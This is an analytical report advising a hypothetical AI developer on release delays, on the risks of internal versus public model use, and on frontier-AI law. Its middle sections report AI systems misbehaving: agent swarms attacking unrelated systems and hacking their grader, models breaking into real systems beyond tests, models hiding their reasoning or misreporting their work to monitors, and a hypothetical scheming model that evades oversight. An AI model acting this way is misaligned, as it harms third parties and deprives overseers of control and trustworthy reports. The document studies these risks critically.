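| 9 June | Anyone, in the form of Claude Fable 5 |
| Three days later | The US government had Fable pulled from sale |
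| By July | Fable was on sale again |

Anthropic said it delayed the release because the model was skilled at hacking. The April programme, Project Glasswing, gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Fable has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. These should keep the model's full abilities from a customer who asks for a working attack on a browser, while one who wants help with an accounting program still gets nearly all of them.

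Information about the model leaked before the April announcement. *Claude Mythos*, a March episode of the Bankless podcast, discussed the leak and reported that cybersecurity experts were getting access first.

According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei in October listed the delay among nine decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He was answering a critic of the company, so he had a reason to stress the cost. Anthropic gave up four months of selling a model nobody else had, but its researchers had the model throughout. The delay also didn't cripple the business. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, when Fable was on sale for three weeks at most, though it might have risen more with an April launch.

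The critic Gary Marcus is harsher, writing in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door". He compares the episode to GPT-2 and calls both a way of playing the press. Some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Amodei, later founded Anthropic. But there seems to have been a real jump in ability, which a publicity stunt wouldn't need. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

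If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April, the trend would have reached the same level in about November. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 studied repairs that hadn't yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. So the delay gave defenders a head start of roughly half a year, which is useful if they repair software in that time, but it couldn't have kept the ability from attackers for much longer.

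Marlow can't simply copy this timetable. Its entire lead is four months, so by the time its equivalent of Fable was ready, the rival would be selling something as good.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, but mainly restricted one ability rather than the whole model. It announced that Astra was the first model to find flaws in real software and chain them into an attack by itself, which crossed the "critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy. Linford (2026) reports in *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* that OpenAI limited the advanced cyber ability to chosen partners in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model itself was on general sale as GPT-6 Astra by the autumn.

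OpenAI's staff had access to Astra before customers did, and the head of Codex credited it with moving plans forward by six months. OpenAI also said it had slowed Astra's development. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning that autumn to improve safety. Slower training delays in-house use as well as sales, so it is a greater sacrifice for a developer than waiting to sell a finished model.

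### The models behind the mathematics

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with an unreleased GPT model. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had obtained with an unreleased version of Claude. The team behind the proof checker Lean then verified the proof, according to the Chinese site Huxiu (2026).

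In these cases the companies released what their models had made but kept the models. The public learned what the models could do, but competitors got far less training material than a sale would have given them. Marlow could similarly sell repaired code or finished research instead of access. Its own staff would have to run each job, so this works best for a few expensive jobs whose results the customer can check.

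Neither company has given a release date for these research models. Mills reports that both have struggled to make their strongest models safe enough for the public, and that some people favor keeping future models in-house and offering outsiders only products built on them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that companies have often not turned on safeguards for in-house use.

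A developer can keep a model from customers and still give others access to it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the evaluators got access to the most capable in-house models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June.

### Selling nothing until the goal

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing sooner because sales would bring commercial pressure and distract from the research. Anything it builds before then is therefore for in-house use only.

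The company had no revenue but raised about $3 billion in its first year on Sutskever's reputation. Anthropic spent twice that on research computing in the first half of 2026. Sutskever was also less firm about the plan by November 2025. He told Patel that the company might change course if superintelligence took a long time, and that there was value in the public seeing powerful AI at work. Marlow has no founder with a comparable reputation and faces a large bill for chips, so this is the least realistic course for it.

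### Measuring the release gap

The best public data on the release gap come from METR's chart of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The chart dates unreleased models from when most employees could use them. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* uses the chart to compare in-house and public capabilities for every day from late February 2026, when an early version of Mythos Preview became available in-house, to late September, when an unreleased model called Model 4 arrived. On average, the in-house models were about 5 points ahead, or 5.4 if we also count the days when Fable was off sale.

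Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best explain all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

The number k measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. With an invented k of 0.1, a model 5 points stronger should score 62% on the same benchmark. But if the weaker model scores 95%, the stronger one should score only 97%, and a 2-point gain is hard to distinguish from luck. This is why the scores of the newest models are so uncertain.

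Only differences between scores on Epoch AI's index are meaningful. When Epoch AI introduced the index, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released 14 months later, at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 this November. Anthropic calculates its version of the index separately, so its points may not match Epoch AI's exactly. Even so, a 5-point difference is noticeable but far too small to mark a new era.

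We can convert the 5-point gap into time by dividing it by the pace of progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points per year, which makes the gap about two months of progress. METR estimates that progress was roughly half as fast before October 2025, so the same gap would have been about four months then.

Several things make the average unreliable. It covers one company for seven months, starting on the day an unusually strong model became available inside the company, which probably raises the average. It also counts the Glasswing partners as having no early access, although they had Mythos Preview from April. But the researchers who trained a model probably had it before most employees did, which would make the real gap longer. The gap also varied a lot. dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models on the chart were only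 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress, and warns that the error bars are large enough for some of the pattern to be noise.

Index points are a poor guide to how much more work the in-house model can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on index scores with the companies' own records of research tasks. The forecasts overestimated how long a task AI could reliably complete by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. The index also leaves out how much computing power each user can afford. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. Even if Marlow sold its best model on the first day, its researchers could still do far more with the model than most customers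 could.

Unreleased models affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are compatible with steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos, but that the in-house models make this hard to believe. Estimates based only on the models on sale rely on old data.

### Why the gap may grow

Patel expects the gap to grow because the costs of releasing a model are rising while the benefits are falling.

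Preparing a release takes staff away from research. Suppose preparing Marlow's model for sale takes 100 of its 1,000 technical staff two months. If those 100 would otherwise have contributed as much to research as their colleagues, Marlow loses 10% of two months' progress, or about six days. If AI later makes research four times as fast, the same preparation loses Marlow 24 days of progress at the old pace. AI might shorten the preparation too, though OpenAI's agents have so far been weak at writing the code that serves models. The backlash over jobs that Patel expects would be another drawback of a release.

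Patel thinks a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of today's AI. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the figures he relies on, which come from a leaked investor letter by the fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that over 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Patel concludes that companies like Anthropic are built for recursive self-improvement, that they "happen to be serving users on the way", and that one day they won't need those users.

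The first figure is more revealing because, if it's right, Anthropic's own use has grown within months by at least 4.5 times as much as its customers' use. The second is a smaller change than it sounds, since Anthropic's accounts already imply a research share of about 73% for early 2026. Both figures are estimates by an investment fund that had a financial stake in AI.

Faster progress also widens the gap. A four-month delay produced a gap of about 5 points at the old pace and produces one of nearly 10 at the recent pace. If the pace doubled again, the gap would be 19 points. So Patel could be right about the gap in capability even if developers released every model as promptly as they do now.

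### What keeps models on sale

The financial benefits of release haven't fallen, and in the first half of 2026 customers rather than investors were paying for Anthropic's research computing. Patel's argument holds only if, at some point, investors would replace that income or the next model is so close that losing a few quarters of income no longer matters.

Shareholders give Anthropic reasons both to sell a model and to hold it back. Anyone has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since November, and a fall in sales would show up in its next quarterly report. But many shareholders bought in because self-improvement might work, and they might forgive lower sales if Anthropic could convince them that it was close to achieving it.

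Competition sets a firmer limit, because a developer that wants customers can't easily hold a model back for much longer than its lead over the next seller. Within that lead, it can keep its best model in-house and still sell one that beats everything else on the market, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. But if open-weight models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, a developer that holds each model back for eight months will be trying to sell something no better than what customers can download. Developers could hold models back for longer if the leaders pulled away from everyone else, which recursive self-improvement might allow.

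In July 2026, Sam Altman promised to put the best models in everyone's hands. Big Technology also quotes him as saying that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." Within three months, OpenAI had limited Astra's strongest cyber ability to chosen partners and published mathematics from a model that nobody outside could buy. That doesn't prove he was insincere, since the rest of Astra did go on general sale. But he gave no deadline and no maximum gap, so Marlow can infer little from his promise about when OpenAI will release its next model. The promise may mainly make it more embarrassing for OpenAI to withhold a model permanently.

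### Which middle course suits which problem

A short delay suits a developer that mainly wants time for its researchers and for release work. With the rough figures from the previous section, Marlow could wait two months without losing exclusive sales if the rival needed two months after launch to catch up. It shouldn't wait longer unless it becomes much surer of its lead.

Selling to selected customers makes most sense when those customers can reduce the danger, as software companies can by fixing their code. It also leaks less than an open sale, because Marlow knows who is using the model. But it would bring in much less money. Fifty partners paying $1 million a year each would bring in $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion a year assumed earlier. Companies left off the list would also have good reason to complain.

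A developer that sells a weakened version keeps most of the revenue if few customers need the blocked ability, as was true of hacking for Fable and Astra. Weakening the model does less to protect a lead in AI research, because AI research is hard to block without also blocking ordinary programming. Anyone training another model on its outputs would also still get nearly everything they want.

Marlow could combine these approaches by giving a few software companies access in the first month, while its engineers build the filters, and opening sales in the third month. Its researchers would have the model from the start. The delay would be about half as long as Anthropic's.

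Delays tend to look temporary to the people inside the company, so the directors should write down a release date and the conditions for it before in-house use begins. These signs would suggest that the delay is becoming permanent:

- The conditions change after the model has met them. Anthropic said it was waiting for better cyber safeguards, and it released Fable when it had them.
- Other companies already sell the dangerous ability, but the model stays in-house. Once GLM-5.3 could attack browsers for $1,000, holding back a model of the same strength would have protected very few people.
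- The gap grows from one model to the next. Marlow should record it in both months and index points, because a steady two-month delay can hide a widening gap in capability.
- New models arrive in-house before the old ones go on sale, and the company starts skipping releases. Anthropic's December charts showed three unreleased models, which could still be a queue.
- The engineers who build filters and customer systems move to research, and nobody replaces them.
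- Next year's budget no longer includes any income from the model.

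## Comparing the dangers of outside use and in-house use

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models to keep attackers from using them, while their own staff kept working with the models. This makes sense if a model is safer inside the company than outside it. That is true of only some dangers, so Marlow's directors need to look at each danger separately.

### Misuse by outsiders

The best-documented misuse is hacking. Since at least October 2026, attackers have used AI to automate several stages of a break-in, from scouting the target to copying its data, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The targets include government and law enforcement agencies. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*,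 adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. We can't tell from these reports how much damage AI has added, because "numerous" gives no figure and the FBI didn't identify the attackers or the US agencies they targeted.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers run hacking software meant for security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resulting agents are cheap, and they work faster and search more thoroughly than people. But they exploit old weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents are also easy to detect, so part of the rise could come from defenders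 noticing these attacks more often than quieter ones.

AI helps defenders too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand security flaws in one month. In early November, experts hadn't yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a similar rate. But David Chismon, a technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because AI systems can't yet reliably defend a network by themselves.

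Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If Marlow's model is four months ahead of anything they can download, selling it without safeguards gives them its abilities about four months early. They could still do a lot of damage in that time if defenders hadn't repaired their software first. Selling to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, reduces the harm.

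Biological weapons are harder to defend against than attacks on software, because a company can often repair its software in days, but a new vaccine takes months at best. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei says Anthropic put very strong biological safeguards on its models after trials of how much they could help gave concerning results. He also says the company has blocked potential attempts to misuse the models for such weapons. A blocked attempt suggests that somebody tried, but not that the model's help would have made the difference between failure and success.

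Safeguards stop most misuse, but determined users keep trying. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. A user who tries a hundred different wordings then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If Marlow closes the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10%, but a reseller who controls thousands of accounts can start again with another one.

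Marlow could stop selling the model if misuse became severe. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, points out that withdrawing a model ends misuse by its customers. But those customers keep whatever they have already got from it, such as working attack code. And if a rival has trained an open-weight model on its answers, anyone can download that model and get some of the same skill, and nobody can recall it.

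### What public use reveals

Customers also find faults in a model, and fixing those faults makes it safer. Suppose Marlow's model has a fault that appears in one job out of 100,000. If Marlow's 1,000 technical staff each run ten jobs a day, the fault appears about once every ten days, and whoever sees it may dismiss it as a fluke. A million customers running ten jobs a day each would encounter it about a hundred times a day, often enough for somebody to notice the pattern.

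Before Mythos 5 came out, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, which weren't hard enough to find the limit of its abilities. METR saw the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

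Outsiders can also test a public model and publish what they find without the developer's permission. But customers are unlikely to find faults that appear only in work they never do, such as training another model. If Marlow has promised not to read customers' data, it could also miss faults they don't report.

### How in-house use could go wrong

Stix and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe how in-house use could do serious harm. A developer has good commercial reasons to make a public model safe, because misbehaviour drives customers away, but those reasons are weaker for a model used in-house. Researchers sometimes use versions that never refuse a request, and they may give a model far wider permissions than any customer would, such as permission to read the company's secret methods, change the company's code and start training runs.

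A flaw in such a model can spread to its successor without any person or model planning it. Suppose Marlow's model tends to report that a job succeeded when it only half worked. Marlow has the model choose examples of good work for training the next model and write the tests that the next model must pass. It picks examples with the same fault and writes tests that don't detect it. The next model has the fault too, perhaps in a stronger form, and passes every test.

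Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a misaligned model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. They imagine a company that tells a model to improve the company's AI research. The model does well, so the company gives it more chips and less supervision. Then safety reviews and human objections start to slow it down. Each time the model quietly gets around one of these obstacles and produces good results, training rewards the behavior. Eventually it routinely seeks resources and avoids oversight, and it could then hold back safety research or shape its successors to share its aims.

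This scenario is hypothetical, and a company could interrupt it at several points, for instance by having people review every change to the training code. But when engineers merge eight times as much code per day, as they do at Anthropic, the same number of reviewers can give each line only an eighth of the attention. Another model could review the code, but it may have the same flaw if it comes from the same training.

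Faster progress also leaves less time to test each new model. In an example from Stix and colleagues, AI raises the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, so a year's progress takes six months. Suppose Marlow needs six weeks to test a model thoroughly. If it finishes a new model every six months, its researchers are using a thoroughly tested model for most of that time. If it finishes one every month, they move to the next model before the tests on the last one end.

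In-house use can also concentrate power, even if the model does exactly what it is told. A company normally needs many people to carry out a big plan, and some of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers using unrestricted access to a model much stronger than anyone else's for manipulation, hacking or even a coup. A government might not notice in time, because better software doesn't need new data centres that outsiders could see.

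Marlow is far from this, since a four-month lead in programming isn't enough to overthrow a government. The danger grows with the release gap. Selling the model reduces the gap, but the seller still holds the weights and can cut off any customer, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

### Why testing before release comes too late

Developers and outside evaluators have done much of their safety testing shortly before a release. METR compares this to crash-testing cars, where testing before sale works because a car mainly endangers the people who buy it. A powerful model can endanger the public before anyone buys it. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Employees can misuse the model, and a misaligned model could sabotage research or try to copy itself to computers outside the company.

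If Marlow uses its model in-house for three months and then tests it for release, the test can't prevent any harm done in those three months. If Marlow never sells the model, it may never run the test at all. METR therefore recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread in-house use, secure a model's weights before building a stronger one, and disclose the dangerous abilities of models that nobody outside the company can use. Ending in-house use wouldn't remove the danger of theft, because the company would still have the weights.

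### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident so far involved unreleased OpenAI models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

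Amodei fears that in six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That forecast is his own judgement, and OpenAI is his main competitor. But he says every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and Anthropic has had its own incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. It had missed some records, and it found the fourth case in August while gathering material for METR, seven months after the break-in in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing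 else as serious.

Claude's belief that it was in a simulation might excuse some of this. It is a weaker excuse for what happened when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute later replayed a scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The institute reported in October that this didn't lower the rate of attacks.

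Nine out of 43 is 21%, but Marlow shouldn't expect anything like that rate in ordinary programming, because the testers had asked for hacking and switched off the safeguards against it. The result is more relevant to in-house use than to a sale, since customers get a model with its safeguards on and a company's own researchers may not.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic had blamed the break-ins on the misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Better isolation would have prevented the four break-ins. But a model that does harm whenever isolation fails is a poor choice for work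 on training code, where it needs wide access to be useful.

METR has also studied agents in ordinary in-house work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to in-house models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR found that agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months, and the study is now nine months old.

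Companies can also weaken their own oversight by accident. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. In one, agents had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. In another, training exposed the model's written reasoning to grading. This is risky because a model can learn to write reasoning that scores well, and then people who monitor the reasoning learn less from it.

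### How well anyone can judge the danger in-house

Anthropic has published the most detailed assessments of its own in-house risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) again found the risk low, and judged that misalignment was less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through in-house use. The report acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

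Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this reasoning for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

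The reason they gave matters more to Marlow than the verdict. Good safeguards could keep working with the next model, but limited ability protects people only until the model improves, and in-house use is meant to improve it as fast as possible. A developer that relies on a model's limited ability has to check again with every new model.

The review has weaknesses too. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed it. The company didn't redact anything and METR didn't change its conclusions, but a veto can make reviewers more cautious even if nobody uses it. But METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that an earlier report, from February, hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that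 the risk from automated research was very low.

Outside scrutiny of in-house models depends heavily on the companies' goodwill. In METR's study of four developers, any company could withdraw without the public finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solid nor central, because it needs good relations with the companies to do its work. In its November study of research speed, METR had to leave out most of its best evidence. In September, Amodei had promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, but this helps the public only if the evaluators can publish what they find.

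Better access won't fully solve the problem, because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger well. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for testing whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests.

### The staff who doubt that the newest models can be released

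More than two dozen people told Mills about the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over their unreleased models. They said the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning completely while others write a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than their developers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders think the companies can fix these problems. Others think they should stop training new models, and some fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

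Mills reports the sources' conclusions but no test results to support them. We don't know which models they meant, how often the models misbehaved or how the older public models would have done on the same tests. A failure to "contain" a model could mean that it broke out of an isolated computer or that it ignored an instruction to stop. We also don't know what share of the staff agrees, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

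The account is still plausible, because models that were probably weaker behaved similarly in the documented incidents. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". If the sources are right, their evidence is at least as strong a reason not to use these models in-house as not to sell them, since the trouble they describe happened inside the companies.

### Whether a model unfit for the public is unfit for AI research

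Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to sell it shouldn't let the model build its successor. He compares doing so to leaving a dog at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park.

Patel thinks that the problems a company must solve before a public release are among those it must solve before a model can safely build its successor. He also thinks that a failure in-house would do more harm than one in public use. If both are true, a model that isn't safe enough for the public can't be safe enough for AI research.

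The claim about a subset is right when the problem is the model's own behaviour. If the model lies about its work or breaks into systems that nobody asked it to touch, Marlow has to fix this before either outside or in-house use. But some of the work before a release only protects against what customers might do. Patel himself lists tasks such as legal work and building user interfaces, which don't affect whether the model is safe for research.

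Malicious users are the main difficulty for the argument. Suppose one person in 100,000 is willing and able to cause a disaster with the model. Marlow should expect about ten such people among a million customers, but there is only about a 1% chance of even one among its 1,000 technical staff. Marlow can also check its employees' backgrounds and log what they do. A model that fails only when a malicious person spends days tricking it could therefore be too dangerous to sell but fairly safe to use in-house.

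Staff vetting has limits. An employee may have access to versions of the model that never refuse, so they wouldn't have to trick it. Vetting also does least to restrain the people at the top of the company, who decide how vetting works and would gain the most from a secret advantage.

Patel replies that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone build a bioweapon, there is no reason to trust them to catch agents tampering with the next model's training data.

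This is partly right, but the two kinds of monitoring differ. A filter for customers screens what people ask for, and it must block very little legitimate work. If it stopped one job in a hundred by mistake, many customers would leave. Marlow's researchers would complain but keep working, so an in-house monitor can be much stricter. But harm is harder to spot in-house, because a small harmful change to training code looks like thousands of harmless ones, while a customer's request for a weapon usually stands out.

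How much the monitoring failure counts against in-house use depends on its cause. If a user found a wording that got past a filter, the failure is weak evidence against in-house use. If the model hid what it was doing, as Mills's sources describe, Patel's reply is convincing, because the in-house monitors would be watching the same model do work in which harm is harder to see.

Danger depends on both how likely a failure is and how much harm it does, so higher stakes in-house don't always mean greater danger. Suppose a failure in-house would do ten times as much harm as one outside, because the damage could carry over to every later model. If the chance of serious misuse is 10% among customers and 0.1% among staff, the danger of misuse is still ten times lower in-house. But if the model has a 1% chance of serious misaligned behaviour in either place, the danger from misalignment is ten times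 higher in-house.

In-house failures aren't always worse than outside ones. If Marlow's model writes experiment code that people check, a failure may waste a week of work, whereas a customer who used it to start a pandemic could kill millions. Patel's premise becomes more convincing as people hand over more of the research to the model. It fits a model that runs the whole process by itself much better than one like Marlow's, which mostly writes code.

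| Reason for not selling the model | Is it also a reason not to use it for AI research? |
|---|---|
| Customers could use it for attacks or weapons | Mostly not, if Marlow vets its staff and secures the weights |
| It breaks into systems or ignores limits unasked | Yes, and usually a stronger one |
| It hides its reasoning or misreports its work | Yes, and usually a stronger one |
| Its filters block too much honest work | No |
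| Rivals could distil it | No |
| The customer systems aren't ready | No |

Patel's argument doesn't cover every danger of in-house use. Even a perfectly honest model that was ready for sale could speed up research until safety work can't keep up, or give a few executives too much power. Patel's proposal to sell a model before it helps build another would still reduce those dangers, by slowing the loop and letting the public see what the company has.

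A good public record is also weaker evidence than a bad one. AdamYedidia, who found most of the argument very convincing, doubts that selling a model without trouble is strong evidence that it is safe for AI research. Suppose customers run ten million jobs and find no sabotage. If they would have noticed any, Marlow can be 95% confident that the rate of sabotage is below about three in ten million for jobs of that kind. But hardly any customers put the model in charge of training another model. A scheming model would also have good reason to behave well for customers and wait for a better opportunity.

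If Marlow's engineers want to hold the model back, the directors should ask them exactly why. If the worry is that customers could use it to attack hospitals, Marlow can keep using it in-house, on isolated machines and with strictly limited access, while it builds better filters. If the model sometimes reports that a failed test has passed, Marlow should stop using it on training code that day, whatever the directors decide about the sale.

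## Rules on using a model before or without releasing it

No law in force in December 2026 would stop Marlow from keeping its model in-house and using it to build the next one. The laws that cover in-house use mostly require developers to publish a safety plan, provide confidential summaries of risk and report serious incidents. In late November and early December, several people proposed stricter rules that would require a developer to wait, or sell the model first, before using it for AI research.

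### What the law requires now

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so some duties begin before the model is ready to use or sell. The main duties on in-house use apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

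A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before it decides to sell a model "or use it extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used in-house gets around oversight. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but the duty to comply makes them binding. If Marlow wrote a waiting period into its framework, it would break the law by using the model before that period ended. It could remove the waiting period later, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

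A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A catastrophe here means a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or escapes control, and which causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The public doesn't see these summaries. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, late amendments removed in-house assessments from the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

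A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it lets outsiders use a new model. A large developer's report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Selling the model to even one bank triggers this requirement, but lending it to METR for evaluation doesn't. Marlow wouldn't have to publish the report if it never sold the model.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside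 a test and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. If thieves copied Marlow's weights and nobody was hurt as a result, Marlow wouldn't have to report the theft under SB 53.

A company that keeps its model to itself could fall below either of the law's thresholds. A developer that sells nothing has little revenue, so a company like Safe Superintelligence could train a very capable model without having to produce a framework or quarterly summaries. Kaplan has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations, so a strong model can also fall below the computing threshold. Marlow would need to add up its own training runs to know whether the law applies.

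New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, says that every three months large developers must send this office a summary of the risks of using their models in-house, and that the deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the law covers models developed or operated in New York and doesn't require outside audits. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says a large developer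 must file a statement of who owns the company before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, which is earlier than any filing California requires.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to California's law and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's July 2026 alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights the law's main addition, an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. Because the audit is due every year, a developer can't postpone it by delaying a release.

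The EU's AI Act (2024) applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. For the most capable models, its duties start during training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in 2025. Signatories assess risks during development, send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale, and report serious incidents within days. They have five days to report a serious security breach, such as a theft of weights, even if no one is hurt. The Act excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market, so most of it would not apply to a model that Marlow never sold.

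Suppose Marlow is over every threshold, finishes its model on 1 March 2027, has it ready for sale on 1 May and plans to finish a successor on 1 August.

| When | What Marlow must do |
|---|---|
| During training | Publish a safety framework, file New York's ownership statement and notify the European Commission |
| 1 March | Review the risks before extensive in-house use, as its framework prescribes |
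| 1 May | Publish the transparency report and send the EU's AI Office its report |
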